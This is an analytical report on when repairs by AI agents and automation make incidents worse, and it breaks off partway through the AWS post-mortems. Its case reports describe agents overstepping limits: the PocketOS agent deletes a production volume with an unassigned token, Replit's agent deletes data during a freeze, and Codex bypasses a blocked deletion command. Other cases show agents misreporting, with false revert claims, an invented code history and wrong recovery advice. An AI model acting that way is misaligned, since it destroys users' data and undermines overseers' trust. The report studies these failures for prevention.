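# When an autonomous agent's repair makes the damage worse

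## What it means for a repair to make an incident worse

People, scripts and AI agents all repair computer systems, and most of their repairs help. But some leave more damage than the fault alone would have caused. A deleted file is about the smallest example that shows how this happens.

Suppose someone deletes a folder of photographs from a laptop and then empties the recycle bin. Windows marks the space the photographs occupy as free, but the data stay there until another file overwrites them. Microsoft therefore advises anyone who wants to recover a lost file to use the computer as little as possible. But the natural response is to download a recovery program, install it, run it, and save whatever it finds to the desktop. Each of those steps can write to the disk that still holds the photographs. CGSecurity's *Recovering deleted files using PhotoRec*, the manual for a recovery tool, warns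 against ever storing recovered files on the filesystem they came from, because the lost data may then be gone for good. If the first program finds nothing and the person tries three more, the third may overwrite photographs that the fourth would have found.

It is better to stop, and then recover onto a different drive. But Windows constantly creates and deletes files in the background, so a laptop left switched on can still overwrite the photographs.

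### Terms

In this report, an incident is an event in which a system is failing or data are disappearing, from the first fault until service and data are back. The official American definition, in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), is narrower. It covers only events that threaten security or break security rules, so it excludes a server crash caused by an ordinary bug, which this report counts as an incident. A repair is any action that a person, a script or an AI agent takes to end or reduce an incident.

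Rollbacks, restores and undos sound alike but do different things. Suppose a shop releases a new version of its website, and the new code starts deleting customers' orders. A rollback returns the software to the earlier version, which stops the deletions but doesn't bring back the lost orders. A restore recovers lost data from a backup or other copy, but if the backup was made at midnight, the morning's orders will still be missing. An undo reverses a specific action. Here it would bring back each deleted order and change nothing else, which is possible only if the system kept the deleted orders somewhere.

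Failover automatically moves work from a component that looks unhealthy to another, for example from an unresponsive database server to its standby. Escalation means stopping and handing the decision to a person, along with the known facts and a record of every action the agent has taken. If the agent stops without providing these, the person has to start from scratch on a system the agent may already have changed.

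### Worse compared with what

A repair is compounding when the damage over the whole incident with the repair, D₁, is greater than the damage over the whole incident without it, D₀. A repair can therefore make things worse for a while without being compounding. Suppose an engineer takes a slow service fully offline for five minutes, which ends a slowdown that would otherwise have lasted all afternoon. The service is worse during those five minutes, but the total damage is lower, so the repair is not compounding.

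The damage that would have occurred without a repair can't be observed. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), a dissertation on Facebook's data centres, describes an incident that shows the difficulty. On 25 October 2013 a faulty hardware module in a network switch began to drop traffic. The traffic quickly shifted to other devices, and the influx used up the processing power of the web and cache servers, which failed 2.4% of requests before recovering about five minutes later. Had the traffic stayed where it was, the broken module would have kept dropping some of it. Nobody could measure how much, so it is hard to say whether the shift made the incident worse. Similarly, when a fault would have cleared by itself, a repair made just before it cleared gets the credit.

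Researchers can judge a repair's effect more reliably by staging failures in a test system, which they can reset completely, unlike a live one. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a data set from 1,664 fault events in a test application of 41 small services. They ran each repair action in an isolated copy, reset the copy, and labelled the outcome as resolved, partial or a "false remediation". These labels are still rough, because "false remediation" covers both actions that fail and actions that worsen the incident. An incident also counts as resolved if the measurements recover within 60 seconds, which leaves out damage that shows up later. The paper starts from the premise that a wrong repair often does more harm than doing nothing. This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish how often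 it happens.

In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people watched recordings of two agents cleaning up after some harm and chose the better one. One criterion was "side harms", meaning new harm from the recovery itself, such as downtime. Counting side harms is useful, but a recovery can cause them and still leave everyone better off. The raters also never compared either agent with one that did nothing, so their choices don't show whether a recovery made the incident worse.

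A repair can fail without making the incident worse. In January 2012, after a software upgrade, a core device in Facebook's network began sending its traffic down a single path and overloaded it, which took out a data centre. Engineers tried rolling back the software, but the load stayed unbalanced until an engineer reset the load balancer by hand and changed a setting. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* gives no sign that the rollback added to the overload. The rollback did take some time, which counts as damage if it delayed a better repair that was ready.

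A compounding repair, in the useful sense, starts with a real incident, where the damage grows while everyone thinks, so stopping allows more of it. Some disasters that start with a fix don't qualify because the original problem is trivial and nearly all the damage is new. For example, an AI coding agent deleted the database of the software company PocketOS while fixing something minor. D₁ far exceeds D₀ in that case, but stopping to ask was the easy choice because waiting would have done almost no harm.

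### The repair loop and five ways it adds damage

Any repair, whether by a person or an agent, is a loop of detecting the fault, diagnosing its cause, choosing an action, acting and checking the result. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes how Google's AI Operator does this. (SRE, site reliability engineering, is Google's name for the work of keeping its services running.) When an alert arrives, the agent runs several investigations in parallel to find a cause, then selects a mitigation. A human engineer must approve the mitigation for critical operations, but the agent can act alone on minor incidents. It then waits for a set period. If the alert clears, the loop ends. Otherwise, the agent investigates again and forms a new plan. If it cannot find the cause, or the situation is outside its permitted limits, it escalates to an engineer and posts its whole investigation.

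The agent's first action changes the system it works on in the second pass, which is one reason errors in a repair accumulate instead of cancelling out. These errors enter the repair loop in five ways.

With a *wrong diagnosis*, an agent applies a sound action in the wrong place. Google's 2016 book on reliability engineering gives an example. Engineers had set up a large storage cluster to leave the first disk of each machine unused, for speed. A year later, set-up automation treated the unused first disk as a sign that the machine had no storage configured and could safely be wiped and set up again. It wiped the entire cluster, though the data survived in live copies elsewhere. The automation was ordinary software preparing machines, not ending an incident, but a repair agent that infers "empty" from "unused" would fail in the same way.

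An agent with *stale or partial information* may reason soundly from an out-of-date picture. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), researchers gave coding agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 did so 65% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini 60.5%; otherwise they changed code that needed no change. When the agents were asked to check first whether the bug was still there, and were explicitly allowed to do nothing, the figures rose to 80.5% and 88.5%. A good part of the problem, then, was that the agents hadn't checked. On a larger scale, the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025 began when automation put an out-of-date plan into effect.

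*Recovery itself can create load*, because the work that leaves a broken component has to go somewhere. This happened to the Facebook servers in 2013. Dai and colleagues mention a subtler version, rolling back a healthy server just as demand spikes, which removes capacity the system needs. In the bad cases, the overload sustains itself after its original cause has gone, which engineers call a metastable failure.

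A repair can also make an incident worse through *an action that cannot be undone*. Reversibility is how likely it is that someone can undo an action in time to matter, and blast radius is how much of a system the action can affect if it goes wrong. The two vary independently. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 incidents involving AI agents, describes an agent exploring a booking system that removed another customer from a waiting list to see what it could do, and could not put the customer back when asked. The action had a tiny blast radius but was irreversible. In 42 of the 695 incidents, the people affected had no effective way to undo, correct or obtain a remedy for what had happened. Many of those 42 had nothing to do with repair, so the number is not an estimate of how often repairs go wrong.

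The last of the five is *loss of the evidence or copies needed later*, which includes the deleted photographs. Unlike an irreversible action, which harms the thing it touches, an action of this sort may harm nothing today but remove the means of a later repair, as when someone deletes old backups to free space on a full disk. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint publication by the cyber agencies of five countries, lists this first among the common mistakes after a break-in. Administrators rush to clean the affected machines before anyone has saved the contents of memory and other traces, so nobody can establish what the intruder did. The advice concerns intrusions, where an adversary is also watching, but at least part of it applies to ordinary faults, because restarting a machine clears its memory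 whatever the reason for the restart.

### What changes when an AI agent does the repairing

Everything described so far could also happen when a person or a script makes the repair. An AI agent, in this setting, is usually a large language model (a system that learns from text to produce language and code) with access to tools. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) calls a system agentic if it keeps track of its state across steps, selects tools or actions, and carries out multi-step plans, possibly with human approval at some steps. A repair agent is an AI agent that can change a live system to fix it.

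An AI agent's credentials matter more than its speed. An agent that runs with the standing access of the engineer who built it can do anything that engineer can do, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google worry that a single errant prompt could bring down the company's global serving infrastructure. A script with equally broad access would run only the few commands somebody wrote down. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also rightly expect an agent's failure to spread further and faster than a human operator's, but scripts are fast too, and Google's storage cluster vanished instantly without any AI.

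The real novelty is that the agent composes its plan during the incident. Engineers can read, rehearse and restrict a script beforehand, but they cannot rehearse a plan that does not exist yet. Malesevic and Heiser add in *AI in SRE*, a shorter Google article from May 2026, that today's AI systems are "not always deterministic", so when a fault recurs, the agent may not produce the plan that worked before. Engineers can still test how often an agent does well, but the evidence is thinnest for agents that make changes, where they need it most. Bilal and colleagues reviewed the research and found it comparatively strong for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete for agents that change configurations or run the whole loop.

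### The case for automatic repair

None of this is a reason to go back to repair by hand, because most faults are routine. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* reports that in April 2018 Facebook's repair software fixed 99.7% of the failures of rack switches, which connect a rack of servers to the network, and 75% of the failures of core devices, many of which ran other vendors' incompatible software. Half of all the repairs consisted of turning a port off and on again. These figures have limits, because the software handled some faults, such as broken fans, by calling a technician, and the success rates don't show how many of the failed attempts did harm. The average rack-switch repair waited a day in the queue and then took about three seconds, so the main benefit there was saving human attention, not speed.

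In other cases, repairs have to be automatic because people are too slow. Failing over one of Google's advertising databases by hand once took 30 to 90 minutes. Google expected several failovers a week, so the manual procedure would have limited availability to 99% at best, or more than three and a half days of downtime a year. In 2009, its engineers finished an automatic system that completed 95% of failovers in under 30 seconds. They saw no sense in having a person press a button called "Allow system to continue to run". They also acknowledged that automatic procedures sometimes make a bad situation worse, and their answer was to confine each one to a well-defined domain.

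That answer is harder to give for an AI agent, because much of its appeal lies in coping with situations nobody defined in advance. Malesevic and Heiser see no need to replace conventional automation where it already works or would be easy to build. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want agents to take over routine, predictable incidents and leave the novel ones to people. Under both recommendations, agents would handle incidents that are familiar in kind but too varied for a script. The success rate of switching a port off and on is very little evidence of how well they will handle those incidents.

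## Case reports of AI agents that caused damage while fixing something

Most of what the public knows about AI agents making repairs comes from people who lost data and from the companies whose products were involved. Both have something at stake and often disagree, so it matters who reported each part of what happened.

In the best-documented cases, including PocketOS, the first problem was minor, so the agent was not making serious existing damage worse. These cases still show how an agent goes from a small fault to a destructive action, and how people recovered the data. A few shorter reports, from developers whose programs were already failing, are closer to a repair made during a real incident.

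### PocketOS: mismatched credentials

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

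Crane wrote that the agent found mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a block of storage) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. To do this, it used a token, a key that lets a program give Railway commands, which it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent one command, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, the live one with the customers' records, and deleting it took nine seconds.

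The only source for what the agent believed is the explanation it wrote afterwards at Crane's request. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume.

Crane thought he had lost three months of data. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the newest copy he could still use was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe also went on billing recent customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database, a problem he expected to take weeks to fix.

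More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data. Crane confirmed on the Monday that the data were back, as Farrant reported in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*. Tom's Hardware described the recovery as "apparently in full".

Mahmoud Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's about the command but not about the backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that Railway keeps further copies at another site in case of disaster. He does not say which copies the company used. Crane also wrote that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the broadest kind was the easiest to create.

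Much of the harm in Abdelwahab's account happened because Railway deleted volumes immediately when a program sent the command directly. People who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, even though they act more slowly and predictably than programs. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

### DataTalks.Club: cleaning up duplicates

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a second website on Amazon's cloud. Nearly everything known about the incident comes from Grigorev, who described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written as alexeyondata, and in Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

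Grigorev manages his systems with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. It records what it has created in a state file. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he put the new site in the same Terraform project as his live course platform, against the agent's advice. He had also just changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the account as empty and planned to build everything again. The plan listed about a hundred new resources, but he expected five or six. He had allowed the agent to work without asking permission, so it was already creating them when he stopped it.

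At this point he had some duplicate resources, which might have cost a little money but were otherwise harmless. He told the agent to find and delete only the new ones, to leave production alone, and to show him the list first. While it worked, he fetched an archive containing the old state file from the other computer. He thought the cleanup was over and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive into its working folder and the old state file replaced the new one, so Terraform's record now described the live platform.

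The agent had been removing duplicates one at a time and could not delete some of them. It then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource listed in the state file. It argued that using Terraform would be cleaner because Terraform had created the resources. This was true of the duplicates, but Terraform had also created the live platform. Grigorev, who did not know that the state file had changed, saw the command and thought it was sensible. The command destroyed the database, the network, the load balancers and the machines that ran the site.

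The person watching the agent let Terraform's destroy command through. In effect, he approved it for one state file and the agent ran it on another. He had asked for a list before the first deletions, but he doesn't mention a new list for the destroy command in either of his accounts. According to his timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, which skips Terraform's usual confirmation prompt.

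Grigorev was calm at first because Amazon backed up the database every night at 2 a.m., but Amazon had deleted those backups when the database was deleted. Around midnight he upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his bill, and within the hour a support engineer found a backup that did not appear in his console. Amazon took about 24 hours to restore it. One of the restored tables held 1,943,200 rows of course answers. While waiting, he had created an empty database to receive the data, and he then had to delete it without confusing it with the restored one. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

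His two accounts report the agent's wording slightly differently. In the post, the agent argues that Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". In the interview, it calls the one-by-one deletions "boring", which is probably his paraphrase from memory. The discrepancy doesn't affect the sequence of events, but it is a reason not to read much into an agent's phrasing when someone reports it later.

### Replit: the loss that was not final

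In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out an AI agent from the programming platform Replit and posting about it roughly daily on social media. Fortune reconstructed the case from those posts. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to the live system, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

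What the agent was trying to fix is the least certain part of the case. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked when its queries returned nothing. If so, the deletion may have been part of an attempt to fix what looked like missing data. Nothing else in Fortune's account shows whether this is what happened.

Lemkin then asked about getting the data back, and the agent told him that Replit's rollback function would not work in this situation. The agent was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed.

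This mistake could have done more harm than the deletion, because a person who believes that data are beyond recovery may start rebuilding and overwrite or throw away what would have restored them. The agent did tell Lemkin about the deletion, but an escalation is only useful if it describes the situation correctly. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge what the agent told him instead of relying on it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

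### Amazon's Kiro: a disputed outage

The case of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, is harder to reconstruct. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times story, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours.

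Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. The company wrote that the event was extremely limited, that it affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts, and that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving a different Amazon coding tool, a claim Amazon called entirely false.

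The two accounts of the December event conflict less than they seem to. Amazon disputes the cause and the importance, but in its statement it does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and it calls the interruption "brief" without giving a length. Amazon also does not say what, if anything, Kiro was trying to fix. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal way to repair a broken environment, so this may well have been a repair. But without a description of the original fault, we can't tell whether the 13-hour interruption was worse.

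Amazon's explanation calls for some caution. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes an internal document about a later series of outages on Amazon's shopping website and app. The document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone removed the reference before the meeting it was written for. Amazon maintains that only one of those outages involved AI and that AI did not cause it. These were different outages, so the removal proves nothing about Kiro, but it suggests that Amazon was less certain internally about what caused its outages than its public statements implied.

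### Repairs to programs that were already failing

Developers who use Claude Code can report problems on its public page at GitHub, a site for sharing code. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected such reports from 13 repositories for *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, a study of 547 failures. Several of the reports describe an agent that kept going while trying to repair something, though only the user witnessed what happened in each case.

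In the report closest to a live incident, an agent detected a process using 401% of a processor, or about four fully busy cores, and then launched more servers in the background. This seems to have happened on a single computer, where new servers compete for the processor that is already overloaded. Adding servers is an ordinary response to overload in a data centre, where each new server brings its own processor.

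Another developer spent eight hours debugging with an agent, which deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that did not work. The developer estimated the damage at 23 days of work. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the loss to the agent's inability to backtrack, and they use the case to illustrate the highest level of their severity scale, reserved for immediate and irreversible harm. Even if no single edit looks alarming, a repair loop can do as much damage as one `destroy` command when each pass builds on the broken code left by the last and nobody has kept a working version.

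In a third report, a user asked an agent to keep the existing design of the part of a program that collected data. The agent redesigned it anyway, and the new code crashed. The agent then tried one fix after another. When asked about the crash, it invented a history of earlier code changes that put the blame elsewhere. It later wrote, "I kept trying different fixes without understanding the root cause". That may not be a reliable explanation, but it matches the behaviour the user described.

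In the fourth case, on 30 September 2025, a developer told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live web service without changing anything already there. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent said that it had reverted the change and that a comparison with the earlier version showed no differences, but the change was still in place. The agent had also added a software library without checking that it would run on the service. The library crashed the live system and forced an emergency rollback. The developer lost several hours.

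If an agent says it has reverted a file when it hasn't, whoever diagnoses the fault next will look everywhere except at that file, which is the real cause. This harms the diagnosis whether or not the agent meant to mislead. Al Hasan and Biswas classify such reports as "deception", but they use the word only for a claim without evidence, not for an intention to mislead.

Newer models have shown a similar pattern. In *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, Tom's Hardware reports that an agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it to undo its own error, then replied, "Sorry, typo". The original mistake appears to have been trivial, and nearly all the loss came from the agent's attempt to fix it.

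### The 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer said on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, and TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* treats the claim as an allegation, so the evidence is weaker than in the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club cases.

The agent's job was to repair software for analysing historical stock option prices. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that it finished most of the tasks, but one involved rebuilding a test environment. The agent wrote its own script to clear out the old environment first, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* on the French site Developpez.com. The old environment contained junctions, which are Windows pointers to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script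 should have deleted the pointers and left those folders alone, but it treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project, and deleted what it found there. It also damaged the project's local history in Git, a system for tracking versions of code. The developer had no remote copy, and the history was unrecoverable.

The case resembles the others up to this point, but the agent then told the developer, "I broke something", and apologised (Fadilpašić, 2026). SC Media UK's account does not make clear whether the agent interrupted the deletion or reported it after the script had finished. Interrupting it would have saved files, whereas reporting it afterwards could only prevent further loss.

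Even a late report is useful. As with the deleted photographs, a developer who is told at once can stop using the disk, whereas an agent trying to reconstruct 48,000 files on its own would have been writing to it. The report was also true, unlike the one about the revert, so the developer knew where to start.

### What an agent's confession is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted his database, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking, had not read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this as the agent "on the record, in writing". One commenter in a FreeBSD forum thread with the same title as Crane's post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, compared the confession to one from a deck of tarot cards. Another thought "confess" was acceptable shorthand for a program listing the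 rules it had broken.

A language model produces an explanation the way it produces anything else, by continuing the text it has been given. When Crane asked for an explanation, that text would have included the agent's instructions, the command it had sent, the result, and his question. Someone else with the same record could have written much the same confession without knowing why the agent acted. The explanation may be right, but its fluency and remorse are not evidence that it is.

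Some statements in the agent's confession can be checked against its log. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the log would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. The statement that the agent "guessed" the deletion would stay within staging is harder to check because it describes a belief. Unless the agent wrote that down before it acted, the log is equally consistent with an agent that never considered whether the deletion could reach beyond staging. The difference matters for prevention because clearer labels on shared volumes might help an agent that misjudges the risk, but would do little for one that never considers it.

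The confession is also questionable because one of the rules the agent admitted breaking did not, as worded, cover what it had done. The rule forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. Crane concluded that the safeguard had failed, which suggests that agents ignore written rules. It may be more accurate to say that this safeguard did not apply, which suggests that somebody should have written a broader rule.

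Other cases also give reason to doubt agents' explanations of their own actions. The agent that admitted trying fixes blindly had earlier offered an invented history of the code as its explanation. The later explanation is more apologetic and fits the facts better, but the same process produced both. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", a word for a human state, and gave a wrong answer about recovery in the same exchange. The record shows only that the agent reported getting no results from its queries and then running commands it had no permission to run.

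Better evidence would be a full log of commands and results, along with any reasoning the agent wrote down before it acted. The most convincing test is to run the same model many times in a copy of the situation, changing one thing at a time, to see what makes it delete the volume. A commenter in the FreeBSD thread suggested something similar, which was to recreate the setting in a sandbox with fake production data and wait. Al Hasan and Biswas note that public issue reports rarely include an agent's internal records, so outsiders usually cannot get even the log and reasoning.

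### Were permissions and backups the real fault?

Many people who read about these cases blamed the owners. The first reply in the FreeBSD thread asked who gives an agent enough control to delete vital data and all the backups. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway customer, sungkhum, asked whether the company would change its system. Another customer answered that people would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key in a random file. Amazon defended Kiro with the same argument, and Grigorev applies it to himself.

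They are mostly right about the size of the damage. If Crane's token had worked only for web domains, the agent's command would have produced an error message. If the 48-hour delay had applied, Crane could have cancelled the deletion on Friday afternoon. Measures like these also work even when nobody understands why the agent acted. Backups mattered just as much. Crane, Grigorev and Lemkin all got their data back, but the developer with the stock-options software had no copy elsewhere and lost the project's history.

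But a permission only makes damage possible. Crane's token could delete volumes from the day he created it, yet a script that used it to manage domains would never have deleted one. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. The excessive role did make that possible, but Amazon doesn't address how likely an engineer with that role would have been to delete the environment. Amazon's own remedy also goes beyond permissions, because it now requires peer review for production access, which adds a second person's judgement.

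Limits on an agent also have to hold when the agent looks for a way around them. The PocketOS agent searched for a token and used one that nobody had given it. Grigorev told Rootly about a post he had seen in which OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was blocked from running a common deletion command and wrote a small program that did the same thing. He thinks a filter on commands is weak protection and that an agent should have no route to the production database. Crane similarly calls written instructions "advisory, not enforcing".

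An agent whose job is to restore a live system needs access to production, unlike the agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, which had no need to touch the live system on the day of each incident. It has to be able to restart, replace and sometimes delete the things it is repairing, just as the agent in the eight-hour debugging session needed permission to delete lines of code. Its owners can still narrow each permission, delay the moment when a deletion becomes final, and store copies where the agent cannot reach them. The remaining risk depends on whether the agent chooses well and stops when it should.

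### What a single case can settle

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, wrote in reply to Crane's first message that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Masad wrote of the Replit deletion that it "should never be possible". Even an atypical case, if well documented, is enough to refute the belief that such damage can't happen. It can also show others a failure to look for in their own systems. Few people would have thought to guard against a state file that changes in the middle of a cleanup, but anyone who uses Terraform with an agent can now check for it.

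Selective reporting makes it hard to judge from these cases how dangerous repair agents are. People rarely post about a credential mismatch that an agent fixed correctly, and journalists understandably prefer to write about a database deleted in nine seconds than one that loses a few rows over a month. The agent in the stock-options case had completed most of its tasks before the one that went wrong, and no newspaper would have mentioned any of them without the deletion. However many such reports there are, they don't provide a failure rate or a comparison with people. Grigorev believes that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file and then run the destroy command. He knows his own habits, but he also says he is still overconfident with Terraform.

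These cases also provide little evidence about the repairs that matter most, those made while something important is failing. The case of the overloaded computer comes closest, but the published summary gives no estimate of how long the overload would have lasted without the extra servers, so the added harm cannot be quantified.

Abdelwahab claims more broadly that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent "tends to keep going, sometimes making things worse". He gives no figures. The long debugging sessions fit his description, but the agent that reported the 48,000 deleted files does not seem to. His own case gives the claim little support, because the PocketOS agent did its damage with one command and then explained itself when asked. People also keep going after a mistake, for example by installing several recovery programs on the disk that held their lost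 photographs, which can overwrite them. Researchers would have to count incidents systematically or stage them to find out whether agents do this more often than people.

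## Post-mortems of automatic repair in cloud services

Companies that run large online services often publish a post-mortem after a serious outage, describing what failed, in what order, and what they plan to change. In these outages, unlike in most of the case reports about AI agents, something important was already failing when the repair began. No AI agent acted in the outages described here; engineers made some of the repairs, and software following fixed rules made the rest.

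### AWS, October 2025: how a cleanup deleted the live plan

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a long outage in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. It began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so software keeps them current by adding new machines and removing broken ones.

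AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two parts to this software. The Planner watches the machines that receive DynamoDB's traffic and regularly writes a new plan for sharing the traffic among them. The Enactor applies the plan to the service's public names, one at a time. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate groups of data centres, so the others can carry on if one fails. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force.

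Shortly before 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, one Enactor was unusually delayed and had to keep retrying its updates. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied the newest to every name. The second Enactor then started a cleanup, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. At about the same moment, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name and overwrote the new plan with its old one, relying on an earlier check that had been correct but was now out of date. The cleanup deleted the old plan because it was many generations behind. That plan was now live, so every address for the main name disappeared.

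Either of two small precautions would probably have prevented this. The Enactor could have repeated its check at the moment of writing, or the cleanup could have skipped any plan in use.

The automation could not repair the damage because deleting the live plan left the system in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply another plan. Running three Enactors protects against one of them breaking, but this state blocked them all. Engineers traced the outage to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

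### Nearly twelve more hours

The original fault lasted two hours and 37 minutes. AWS puts the end of the whole event at 2:20 p.m., nearly twelve hours after the fault was fixed. Systems caused much of the disruption in between as they recovered.

The first trouble was in EC2, which rents out virtual machines. A management program holds a lease on each physical server, a temporary claim that it renews by checking the server every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since 11:48 p.m. Virtual machines already running stayed up, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

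At 2:25 a.m. the management program began to re-establish leases across the region. The region had so many servers that the attempts timed out, and each time-out added another attempt to the queue. Suppose the program can process 1,000 attempts a minute and each expires after five minutes. Any attempt with more than 5,000 ahead of it will expire before its turn. If the program still spends time on expired attempts and queues a new one for each, it can work at full speed without the queue getting any shorter. This is a metastable failure, because it continued after DynamoDB was working again.

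AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several mitigations. At 4:14 a.m., they limited incoming requests and began restarting selected machines that ran the management program. The restarts emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again, although EC2 still refused many customers' requests because of the limits.

The next backlog formed in the system that sends each new virtual machine its network configuration. By 6:21 a.m. configurations were arriving late, so machines started before they could communicate properly. AWS's Network Load Balancer, which distributes traffic across machines, put some of them into service anyway. Its health checks then alternated between failing and passing on healthy machines. Each failure took a machine out of DNS until a later check passed.

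This switching overloaded the health-check system. Its checks slowed, which triggered automatic failover away from whole availability zones, AWS's name for separate groups of data centres within a region. The failover removed working capacity, and customers whose remaining machines could not carry the load got connection errors. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers switched off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. This brought the healthy machines back into service and, according to AWS, resolved the connection errors.

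Network configuration did not return to normal until 10:36 a.m., an hour later. If the errors ended while their original cause was still present, the failover must have been causing much of the damage. The timing is less certain than this suggests, because AWS says elsewhere that the load balancer's problems lasted until 2:09 p.m., when it switched failover back on. Even so, a live incident rarely allows such a direct comparison of conditions with and without a repair.

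Automatic repair failed in a similar way in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service. When a Redshift machine's credentials expire, software replaces the machine. It began replacing machines while EC2 could not reliably start new ones, so the replacements stalled and left the affected clusters marked "modifying", a state in which they could not answer queries. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than a day after it had repaired DNS. AWS does not explain how well these clusters would have worked with expired credentials, so the full harm done by the attempted replacements is unknown. But the software could have confirmed that a new machine was available before taking the old one out of use.

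### AWS, April 2011: copies of copies

Fourteen years earlier, AWS had an outage involving automation designed to protect customers' data. Its storage service, EBS, provides virtual disks called volumes and keeps copies of each on more than one machine. When a machine loses contact with another that holds a copy of the same volume, it treats that machine as failed and looks for space to make a new copy, a process AWS calls re-mirroring. The volume accepts no reads or writes until EBS settles which copy is in charge, but finding space for the new copy normally takes milliseconds.

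At 12:47 a.m. on 21 April 2011, during a network upgrade, AWS engineers mistakenly sent traffic from part of the storage system onto a small backup network that could not carry it, and many machines lost contact with one another. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011), when the engineers reversed the change and the connections came back, a large number of machines began looking for space to copy their data at the same time. They soon used up the free space, and those that had found none kept searching. About 13% of the volumes in the affected availability zone were stuck.

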